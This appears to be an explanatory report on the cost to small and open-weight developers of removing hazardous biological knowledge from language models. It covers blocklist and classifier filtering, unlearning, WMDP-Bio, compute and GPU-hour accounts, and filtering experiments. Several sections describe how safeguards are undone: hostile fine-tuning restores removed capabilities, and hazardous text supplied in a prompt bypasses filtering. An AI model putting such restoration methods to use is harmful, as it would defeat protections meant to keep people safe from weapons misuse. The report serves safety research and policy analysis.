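# Whether small and open-source AI developers can afford to remove hazardous knowledge from their models

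## What a removal requirement would ask of a small developer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process of setting them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

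Hazardous knowledge means information that would materially help someone build a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some researchers propose keeping it out of a model from the start, or removing it before the weights are released, so that developers can continue to publish their models. A removal requirement would be a law or contract term requiring that a model lack specified hazardous knowledge before release. Many publishers of open models are small developers, which include companies, university groups and non-profits that train or adapt models on budgets far below those of the leading laboratories. Whether they could afford to comply depends on what work removal involves.

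### How a model learns facts, and why release is final

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which it learns from a very large body of text. At each step, the training program compares the model's predictions with the actual text and adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes factual learning as the accumulation of these small changes. Each encounter with a fact raises its probability a little, and some of that gain fades over later steps. On this account, the probability of a fact that few documents mention never rises much, which would explain why models do badly on obscure subjects.

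Expert knowledge about pathogens is fairly obscure. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is a joint project of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In it, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues write that they suspect precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents. If they are right, a developer can remove those documents and keep the model ignorant of one subject without making it less competent in others.

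Many developers end pretraining with annealing, also called midtraining, a shorter stage that uses higher-quality and specialist text. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, which anyone who holds the weights can also do. Neither stage offers an easy way to remove knowledge the model has already learned. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that removing it later is hard.

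Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall or correct every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues say is downloaded over 3 million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies survive elsewhere and nobody has to install a corrected version. A safety filter released with the weights does not help much either, because the user can switch it off.

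### Filtering, unlearning and testing

A removal requirement could impose any of three tasks, or all of them.

Data filtering means removing documents or passages on a hazardous subject before the model trains on them. The cheapest tool is a blocklist, a list of terms that a program finds by simple text search. A filter classifier is a small model that scores whether a document is about the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues built a pipeline that sends documents with at least two blocklisted terms to a classifier and keeps the rest in the corpus without classifying them.

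Unlearning changes a finished model so that it no longer shows knowledge it has acquired. The developer typically trains the model further on one set of text to forget and another to keep, so they don't need the original corpus. The method's weak point is tamper resistance, which is how much further training, data and money it takes to restore a removed capability. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning and that filtering the pretraining corpus is more tamper-resistant.

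In adversarial release testing, the developer tries to draw out or restore the hazardous capability before release, as a determined misuser might, with hostile prompts or by fine-tuning the model on the papers it is not supposed to know. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make the attempt laborious. A model that lacks some knowledge after a hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning may have it after a hundred thousand. Whoever writes the requirement would have to specify how many steps the model must withstand, and no standard procedure for the testing exists yet.

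Even perfect removal would not stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in its prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biology questions well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly advises against relying on filtering alone, though it ranks filtering among the most durable defences available.

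### What WMDP-Bio measures

Researchers cannot publish a test made of real weapons information, so they measure harmless proxy knowledge, such as facts about dual-use virology. The usual test is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a public multiple-choice benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built with specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its questions cover precursors to hazardous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. This material falls between general biology, which is worth keeping, and actual instructions for a weapon, which are too dangerous to print.

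According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's plain-language account of the project, WMDP-Bio has about 1,200 questions with four options each. They cover six topics: dual-use virology, the history and methods of bioterrorism, reverse genetics (rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequence), enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and ways access to pathogens might widen. The test comes with two collections of scientific papers, one covering knowledge to remove from a model and the other knowledge to keep. Developers use these to build blocklists, train classifiers and run attacks.

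A removal requirement that only set a pass mark on WMDP-Bio would share the test's flaws. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a high score does not prove danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. A model can also raise its score without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they evaluated on reduced sets of questions.

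### Who could do what

A small developer that pretrains a model from scratch, such as EleutherAI with its 6.9-billion-parameter models, can perform all three tasks. It controls the corpus, so it can filter the data, but it has little room for error. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train again from the beginning. A large laboratory can afford a second run, but a group that has spent its year's computing grant on the first probably can't.

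Far more small developers adapt someone else's model than train their own, because pretraining a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They fine-tune it for uses such as an under-resourced language, legal drafting or medical notes. They can't filter the pretraining data because the model has already been trained, and Li and colleagues give this lack of access as one reason for working on unlearning. These developers can filter their own fine-tuning data, apply unlearning to the model they downloaded, and run release tests on the result. They can also break a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the hazardous knowledge. A small developer's compliance may therefore depend on what the upstream developer did months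 earlier.

Academic groups that train specialised biological models need different methods of filtering and testing. They typically release protein language models with open weights. These models learn from amino acid sequences, so developers cannot search the data for blocklisted English terms or test the models with multiple-choice questions in English. They can instead leave out proteins according to the organism they come from. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports doing this for models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filters ranged from excluding all viral proteins and their relatives to excluding only proteins from viruses that infect humans. In models with at least 35 million parameters, filtering reduced performance on viral proteins but not on others. The same study tested durability by fine-tuning the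 models on the excluded proteins and measuring what it took to recover the lost performance. Academic groups can therefore filter their data and test the results. They could also use unlearning in principle, but it is less useful to a group that chooses its own training data.

### The barrier-to-entry argument and its reply

Removing hazardous knowledge appeals to people who value open models because there seems to be less reason to forbid publishing weights that don't contain it. The argument against requiring removal starts with the fact that compliance costs money, and part of that cost is fixed. Someone has to decide what counts as hazardous, write and check the blocklist, label examples for the classifier and devise the release test, and this work is much the same for a small model as for a large one.

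Suppose the fixed part of the cost came to $200,000, roughly what the WMDP project spent on its questions in three fields. That would add 0.1% to the budget of a laboratory that spends $200 million on a model, and 40% to that of a non-profit that spends $500,000. Some developers in the non-profit's position would stop releasing models, or would build on a large firm's model instead of their own. A firm that keeps its weights private also has safeguards that an open developer lacks, since it can screen what users ask and what the model answers, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes. A rule meant to preserve open development would then favour large, closed companies.

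Stella Biderman, executive director of EleutherAI, which has worked on removing hazardous knowledge from models, told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that such research is too expensive and slow for most academic and non-profit groups. EleutherAI says the same about pretraining research generally. But a research project has to train several models, filtered and unfiltered, to compare them, while a developer that only has to comply with a removal requirement would train one.

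The counterargument is that the costs are small and developers can share them. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtering took less than 1% of training compute. Once somebody has paid a fixed cost and published the result, other developers don't have to pay it again. The WMDP questions are free to use, and O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code. OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o for its open-weight model, which shows that a filter can be reused on a later model, at least within one company. Biderman also takes this side, and told Goldman that publishing the work "enables more people to do better".

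The dispute is largely about how much of the cost is fixed, and how much of that fixed cost small developers will still bear if tools are shared. A published blocklist of English scientific terms does little for a developer with a Vietnamese corpus, and a shared classifier reflects its makers' view of what is hazardous. The burden also depends on whom the rule covers, since a law may exempt models too weak to be dangerous.

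### Four measures of affordability

"Affordable" can mean at least four things: the share of training compute that removal takes, the money it costs, the expert labour it needs, and the usefulness the model loses. The compute share is the easiest of these to report and also to misread. It is the number of FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) spent on removal divided by the number spent on training.

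Even a small share of a model's training compute can be hard for a small developer to obtain. The filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* took under 1% of the compute but occupied 80 of Nvidia's H100 processors for about a day and a half. A university group with eight of them would need about fifteen days, if the work divides evenly. The burden is larger still relative to the compute used by a developer who only fine-tunes an existing model. The models in that study trained on 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning one of them on 300 million tokens takes about one part in 1,800 of the original compute, so a removal step that used 1% of the pretraining compute would take about eighteen times as much as the entire fine-tuning run.

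An estimate in FLOPs leaves out nearly all the expert labour. Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team then screened the set against American export controls. A start-up without a virologist cannot do that, however many processors it rents. The engineering may be getting easier. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) says that filtering with models takes more technical skill than keyword matching, but that better language models are bringing it within reach.

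How much usefulness a model loses through removal depends on who uses it. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that discards whole documents also discards harmless text. A company that makes a homework tutor may never notice the loss. However, WMDP-Bio includes viral vectors among its hazardous topics, and gene therapy uses them. For a small firm building a research assistant for gene therapy, removal could require almost no compute but leave the firm without a usable product.

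### Two statements about cost

Two published claims about the cost of filtering seem hard to reconcile. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that filtering the large datasets behind general-purpose models can be difficult "due to high costs", filtering errors and damage to data quality. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute report an overhead below 1% of training compute. Yet the two publications share a contributor, Stephen Casper, who belonged to the report's writing group and was joint first author of *Deep Ignorance*. The report also cites *Deep Ignorance* as a sign of filtering's promise, and *Deep Ignorance* mentions the "high, direct costs" of curating web-scale data.

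Both works cite the same source for those costs, *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021). The team, at the Canadian company Cohere, wanted to remove racism, jingoism and hate speech from 366 gigabytes of text. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the unfiltered text, then used it to score the opening of every document by how naturally a hateful sentence would follow. They called relying on such a model computationally intensive. To save resources, they tried models of 128 and 355 million parameters, but these did not reliably find the right text. Precision was also poor. In a sample that eleven colleagues labelled by hand, 83% of the documents marked for removal were harmless.

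The source cited for "high costs" concerns a different subject and a method that ran a comparatively large model over the whole corpus, whereas the 2025 pipeline checks most documents with only a text search. This makes the source weaker evidence of what removing biological knowledge costs now. The 1% figure covers only compute, and leaves out money, expert labour and lost usefulness.

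## Cost accounts: the price of filtering a training corpus

The claim that filtering takes less than 1% of training compute rests on a five-line table in an appendix to the paper by O'Brien and colleagues. Some lines cover work that somebody has to do only once, and others cover work that grows with the corpus, a difference that matters a great deal to a small developer.

### From labelled papers to a blocklist

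O'Brien and colleagues say their method assumes access to labelled examples of the knowledge to be removed. They had them because the WMDP project shares 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. They set some papers aside for testing and built the blocklist from 15,231 of the proxy-knowledge papers.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, extracted scientific terms from each paper that were unlikely to appear in general text. It then checked whether each term on its own was related to biological risk. To remove terms too common in ordinary biology, the researchers kept a term only if papers with proxy knowledge accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. That left 6,178 terms. A sample of 100 printed in the paper includes "filoviruses", but also "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "firefly luciferase", an enzyme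 that laboratories use as a marker.

About 91.6% of the 410 million pretraining documents and 90.6% of the 89 million annealing documents contain fewer than two listed terms. A text search on ordinary processors is enough to identify these documents, which stay in the corpus. The remaining 43 million or so go to the classifier.

A blocklist's recall is the share of relevant documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of caught documents that are relevant. On test documents from the WMDP collections, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When O'Brien and colleagues added web pages that Llama had labelled, precision fell to 44% while recall stayed at 98%.

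The second recall figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the blocklist had already flagged every web page in that test and so could not have missed any of them. The paper does not estimate how many relevant web pages contain fewer than two listed terms, as a talk explaining the same biology in plain language might.

The same labels give a rough estimate of how often the blocklist flags harmless pages. Llama labeled about 8,500 of roughly 75,000 flagged web pages, or 11%, as containing proxy knowledge. If that sample is typical, a developer that used the blocklist alone would discard nearly eight harmless pages for every relevant one. The classifier is meant to keep some of those harmless pages in the corpus.

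### The classifier

The researchers built the classifier by training ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 documents to score each text between 0 and 1. About 74,000 of the documents came from the WMDP collections and were mostly scientific papers. A web corpus also contains news stories, exams and lectures, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those styles, which added another 64,000. The last 60,000 were flagged web pages labelled by Llama.

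ModernBERT reads a long document in chunks, and the pipeline removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used a very low threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2%. Changing the threshold takes no extra compute, but it affects how much harmless text the developer loses.

A developer can also skip the classifier and discard everything the blocklist flags. The filtering run then needs no graphics processing units (GPUs), the expensive chips that train and run models, but it removes 8.4% of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues add in their plain-language account that even the two-stage version used no large language model during the main run, because Llama was used only in the preparation.

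### The compute account

Training compute, in FLOPs, is commonly estimated as roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. O'Brien and colleagues measured a factor of 8.32 in their runs, mainly because their training program saved memory by calculating some intermediate results twice. One of their models, with 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs to train.

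The paper compares that with the most expensive version of its filter, which applies both stages to all the data. The percentages for single rows are the paper's figures divided by the training total.

| Work | FLOPs | Share of training compute | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% | Once |
| Generating synthetic text | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% | Once |
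| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% | Once |
| Classifying flagged pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% | For each corpus |
| Classifying flagged annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% | For each corpus |
| Total as printed | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% | |

"Distillation" presumably means collecting Llama's labels for web pages to train the classifier. The rows add up to 2.61 × 10²⁰ rather than 2.62 × 10²⁰, apparently because of rounding. O'Brien and colleagues kept the same figures in the version they published at the ICLR 2026 conference.

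Building the filter was a one-off task that took about 1.84 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 70% of the total. Running it took the remaining 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the only part that depends on how much text there is to filter.

The 0.83% figure is less exact than it appears. The largest row lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the source of the synthetic text, but according to the description of the method, a model with 8 billion parameters did the rewriting. No row lists the extraction of blocklist terms by name, though one of the Llama rows may include it. If the training run had needed only the usual six operations per parameter per token, the same filter would have taken 1.16% of training compute. None of this changes the order of magnitude, and for a model of this size, filtering takes about 1% of training compute.

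### How the share changes with model size

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the share may fall for larger models, but they do not work out by how much. Their figures are enough for a rough formula, which is not in the paper:

share = F / (8.32 × P × D) + c / (8.32 × P)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. F is the compute needed to make the filter once, 1.84 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Running the filter takes c, about 1.4 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token of the corpus (7.7 × 10¹⁹ divided by 550 billion). The first term shrinks as either the model or the corpus grows. The second depends only on the size of the model, because filtering compute and training compute both grow in proportion to the corpus.

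| Parameters | Training tokens | Making the filter | Running the filter | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 110% | 1.7% | 112% |
| 1 billion | 550 billion | 4.0% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| 6.86 billion | 550 billion | 0.58% | 0.25% | 0.83% |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 0.002% | 0.024% | 0.03% |

The compute needed for filtering, as a share of training compute, falls steeply as models grow. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used, the share is about seven times theirs. If that model is trained on only 20 billion tokens, a plausible university project, making the filter takes more compute than training the model. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, filtering would be a very small share, even though it would use nearly nine times as many FLOPs as it did for O'Brien and colleagues.

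The formula assumes that every developer builds the same filter and that the blocklist flags the same proportion of any corpus. A corpus heavy in biology would cost more to filter because more documents would go to the classifier. A large laboratory might also want a better classifier than ModernBERT, which would raise its spending above 0.03%. O'Brien and colleagues expect a tighter blocklist to lower the cost by flagging fewer documents. A developer that reuses an existing filter pays only the second term, so the very high figure for the smallest project applies only if it has to build its own.

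### Machine time tells a different story

Developers rent or queue for machines by the hour, and they pay for idle hours as well as busy ones. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training one model took about 15,632. Measured in GPU-hours, filtering cost about 18% as much as training, rather than 0.83%. The 18% excludes preparing the filter, unless the run included that work.

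At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, the filtering run would cost about $11,500 and the training run about $62,500. Neither figure includes staff costs.

The paper does not explain the gap between 0.83% and 18%. If the GPUs had run as fast as they did in training, the classifier's 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs would have taken 38 GPU-hours, and all the computation in the account, including the one-off work, would have taken about 130. One possible cause is that the GPUs sat idle while ordinary processors searched half a billion documents for blocklisted terms. If so, another developer could do the search on cheap machines and rent GPUs only for the 43 million flagged documents. But the classifier may also have run slowly for some other reason, in which case separating the two steps would help less.

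On this evidence, filtering 550 billion tokens costs between about $150 and $11,500 in GPU time, depending on the engineering. A developer who can spend $62,500 on training can probably afford the upper figure. Filtering is a heavier burden for a group training a smaller model, because the time it takes doesn't depend on the size of the model. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on the same text at the same efficiency would take about 2,300 GPU-hours, less than a filtering run of 2,880 GPU-hours.

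### Labels, staff and donated machines

O'Brien and colleagues did not have to pay for their expert labels because the WMDP project had paid for them as part of the $200,000 or more it spent. They do not say how much of that sum went on biology. At $4 per GPU-hour, $200,000 would buy 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model three times.

A developer filtering for proxy knowledge in biology can use the same labelled papers without paying that sum. If a removal requirement also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which WMDP does not, somebody would have to make new labels first. The biology filter depended on labelled papers at every stage. They were the source of the blocklist terms and, either directly or as rewritten versions, of most of the classifier's training documents, and the tests of the filter also used them.

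O'Brien and colleagues bring up the $200,000 when discussing how someone might restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. That person would need a collection of relevant documents, which the researchers estimate could require tens of thousands of dollars and expert input. Expensive labels therefore help protect a filtered model once it is public, but they may also keep a small developer from making a filtered model for a new subject.

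The paper does not record staff time, but it does describe the work involved. The researchers wrote and tested prompts for extracting terms, checking them and labelling web pages. They tried two older classifiers before settling on ModernBERT, searched for a good cut-off for the blocklist, and chose a threshold for the classifier. If an engineer who costs $150,000 a year spent two months on this, the labour would cost $25,000, more than twice the price of the filtering run. These figures are assumptions and may be well off, but staff costs would have to be very low for machine time to be the main expense.

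The cloud company CoreWeave donated the GPUs that EleutherAI used to develop the filters. A developer without a donor would have to pay for that computing time. Getting a filter right usually takes more than one attempt, so the donated time may have exceeded what the final run used. O'Brien and colleagues do not say how much GPU time they received.

The team did pay for pretraining, under a $476,000 contract that covered all the project's pretraining runs. The list of released models implies four pretraining stages of 500 billion tokens and eight annealing stages of 50 billion, which together equal about 4.4 full training runs, or 68,000 GPU-hours. If the contract paid for nothing else, the price was about $7 per GPU-hour. More likely, some of the money went on discarded runs or on time lost to the hardware problems mentioned in the acknowledgements. In either case, a full run's worth of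 released training cost about $109,000, well above the $62,500 that a price of $4 per GPU-hour would suggest. A small developer's budget should allow for a similar gap.

### The unfiltered twin

Most of that contract paid for comparison, including a baseline model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered data with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens as the filtered models. Without the baseline, they could not have attributed a low score on WMDP-Bio to the filter, because a model may also score badly if it is small, was trained on too little text or has had little exposure to multiple-choice questions.

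A developer that had to prove in the same way that its filter worked would have to train two models and could release only one of them as compliant. At $4 per GPU-hour, the second model would add another $62,500. Training it would take about 120 times as much compute as the filter. A requirement to filter could therefore add around 1% to a small developer's training compute, while a requirement to demonstrate the filter's effect with a second model could double it.

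A smaller pair of models would be cheaper to train, but if they were very small, both might score close to 25% on WMDP-Bio, the score expected from blind guessing, whether or not the filter worked. O'Brien and colleagues kept training until their models could get 50%, because a filter's effect is visible only if the unfiltered model scores above chance. Developers could also save money by sharing one pretraining run between the two models and annealing them separately. Annealing uses 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, so the second model would add about 9% of the cost of a full run, but the comparison would test only the filtering of the annealing data.

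A developer has much less need to train an unfiltered twin if another team has already tested the same filter on a similar corpus. A regulator could also decide that a low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is enough, whatever caused it. That decision would matter more than any figure in the FLOP table to a developer who can afford only one training run.

### What developers already pay to filter for quality

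Developers who pretrain on web text already run classifiers over it to separate informative pages from advertising and junk. If a corpus has to go through a classifier anyway, removing hazardous knowledge adds the cost of one more label.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one such filter. Llama-3-70B scored 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, and the team trained a much simpler model to imitate those scores. Running it over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, or $24,000 at $4 an hour. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, keeps 1.3 trillion tokens.

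For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the San Francisco company Essential AI trained a model with half a billion parameters to label every document in 12 categories, including subject, type and the level of education it assumes. Labelling 23.6 billion documents took about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD's MI300X chips. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024), which describes a Chinese corpus, reports that running a quality classifier of about the same size over 1.5 billion samples took 9,700 GPU-hours on Nvidia's older A100s.

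| Work | Text | GPU-hours | Per trillion tokens | Per million documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets*, quality | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 (H100) | 400 | – |
| *Essential-Web v1.0*, 12 categories | 24 trillion tokens | 90,000 (MI300X) | 3,750 | 3.8 |
| *CCI3.0-HQ*, quality | 1.5 billion samples | 9,700 (A100) | – | 6.5 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology | 0.55 trillion tokens | 2,880 (H100) | 5,200 | 5.8 |

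The chips differ in speed, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the biology filter used about as many GPU-hours per document as two filters that ran a model on every document, although it ran one on fewer than one in ten. The 2,880 hours therefore look more like a sign of inefficiency than a requirement of filtering. At FineWeb-Edu's rate, classifying all 550 billion tokens would have taken 220 GPU-hours, or 1.4% of the time needed for training.

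Filtering for quality before filtering for hazardous knowledge also lowers the cost. O'Brien and colleagues started from DCLM, a public corpus whose makers had already applied a quality filter. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, that filter keeps the best-scoring 10% of documents, so the biology filter did not have to process the other 90%. A developer that filtered for hazardous knowledge first would have about ten times as many documents to search.

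Essential AI's measurements allow a rough estimate of the cost of adding a label. Its model writes its labels as text, using about 51 tokens for the 12 categories, or a little over four tokens each. Shortening the output from 791 tokens to 51 made labelling about ten times faster. If labelling time is proportional to output length, a thirteenth label would add about 8%, or some 7,500 GPU-hours for the whole 24 trillion tokens. For a corpus the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues used, it would add about 170 GPU-hours, or roughly $700 at the same assumed price.

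This low figure applies only if the developer requests the label while the model is already processing the document. Adding it later means processing the whole corpus again. Essential AI mentions a way to avoid this, though it did not use it. The model produces a numerical summary of each document, called an embedding, which is stored so that a small classifier can work from it later. The same change would also have made Essential AI's labelling 2.7 times faster.

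Preparation adds to the cost here too. Before it could train the small classifier, Essential AI had a 32-billion-parameter model label 104.6 million documents, which took at least 20,000 GPU-hours at the speed it reports. Its tests suggest that about a seventh of the training data would have produced a similar classifier, so a later developer could spend less.

Using a large language model on every document is still too expensive for almost everyone. *LittleLearner* (2026), which tries to exclude everything beyond American fifth-grade level from a training corpus, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. Like the other projects, it instead used a language model to label a sample, then trained cheaper classifiers on those labels.

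Some developers use an even cheaper tool, fastText, a simple program that classifies a text largely by the words in it and runs quickly on ordinary processors. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes using one fastText classifier to sort a whole web corpus into 24 topics and another to score its quality. *MoganBERT-TR* (2026) describes a project that trained a Turkish language model. The team found no ready-made quality classifier for Turkish, so it built one. Its first good classifier handled about 96 documents a second, so the team used its decisions to train a fastText version, which handled about 8,880 a second and agreed with the original 94.4% of the time. At those speeds, a corpus of 410 million documents would take 49 days with the first classifier and 13 hours with the second.

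This is the most encouraging of the cost figures for a small developer, but a disagreement rate of 5.6% matters more when the subject is hazardous. A few advertisements left in a corpus do little harm, whereas a filter for hazardous knowledge has to find nearly all of a small set of documents. *Essential-Web v1.0* tested fastText on another rare subject, mathematics. To catch 98.5% of the pages on known mathematical websites, fastText had to flag 47.9% of all documents. At a stricter setting it flagged 3.8% but caught only 74.6%. Essential AI calls these classifiers simple baselines, and more careful training would probably improve them. Its 32-billion-parameter model caught 98% while flagging 0.5%, and the small model trained to imitate it did almost as well.

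Another difference is that quality filtering benefits the developer. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on the unfiltered text. Developers pay for that filter because it gives them a better model for the same training budget. They don't have that reason to pay for a biology label, even if it adds little to the cost.

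## Training experiments: what filtering achieves and what it takes away

A cheap filter is worth using only if the resulting model lacks the hazardous knowledge and is still useful. Researchers test this by comparing models trained on filtered data with otherwise identical models trained on unfiltered data. At least six teams have published such comparisons since August 2025. Most of their models are small by commercial standards, so the results apply fairly directly to small developers.

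### Filtering at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with four filtered ones, which used the blocklist and the classifier in different combinations. They measured proxy knowledge with two tests. The first was WMDP-Bio without the 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone. The second left the four options out of the prompt and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing gets 25% on both.

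| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Options shown | Options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
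| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

With the options hidden, every filtered model did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, the filtered models still scored 9 to 12 points above chance, so filtering removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from tricks for choosing between options, since it almost disappears when the options are hidden. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored lower because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and one filtered model by two points each, so the gap between them stayed the same.

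The cheapest filter, the blocklist alone, lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by 1.7 points. Sending flagged annealing documents to the classifier, instead of discarding them all, recovered nearly all of that loss. The higher general average in the same table row deserves little weight because most of the gain comes from one test, predicting the last word of a passage. The paper gives two scores on that test, 47.1% and 51.9%, for what appears to be the same unfiltered model.

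O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering did not degrade unrelated capabilities, though they warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. They also fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

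Filtering did not stop the models from using an abstract supplied in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from WMDP papers. Adding circuit breaking, an unlearning method, made the filtered models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find such text with a search tool could also read it without a model, so the model may add little.

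The team also ran training experiments with false biology, which showed no clear benefit. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers with false information and mixed the results into the annealing data, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn later. In many cases, the models' scores on proxy knowledge rose instead. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to pick out likely answers.

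### Choosing a filter without training a model

Anthropic tried to remove material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding it. The cheapest searched for a list of named substances and other hazardous terms. Others included a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, a fastText classifier, and a prompt asking the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document.

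The researchers had no labelled documents for testing the filtering methods, so they had Claude write some, basing the harmful ones on WMDP questions and the harmless ones on MMLU science questions. On a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model got 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so the researchers used the small model instead and tried adding other methods to it.

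The filters ranked differently in pretraining. A two-step filter that combined the small model with Sonnet's judgement slightly raised the trained model's score on harmful questions instead of lowering it. Adding the list of names did not consistently help. The small model alone did as well as anything else Chen and colleagues tried. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may not capture what counts as harmful.

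This is partly good news for a small developer, because the filter that worked best was one of the cheaper ones. But the developer could not have identified it from the classifier scores. Chen and colleagues identified it by pretraining pairs of models, and a developer that can afford only one pretraining run has to rely on someone else's comparison.

At the filter setting Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. This drop of 2.9 points is modest, but they describe it as a 33% relative reduction because filtering shrank the model's margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Their post gives the model size only as "medium" and does not report the cost of the filtering. They left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

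### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, two researchers tested whether a developer could remove a hazardous paragraph from a document and keep the rest. Their classifier flags individual tokens as hazardous. In one version, the training program skips the flagged tokens when it adjusts the weights. In the other, it also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never receives them as input.

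The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show much dangerous capability, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology as the related subject they wanted to preserve. They trained 521-million-parameter models after removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens from the training data. When both methods reduced the models' knowledge of medicine by the same amount, removing individual tokens did less damage to their knowledge of biology than removing whole documents.

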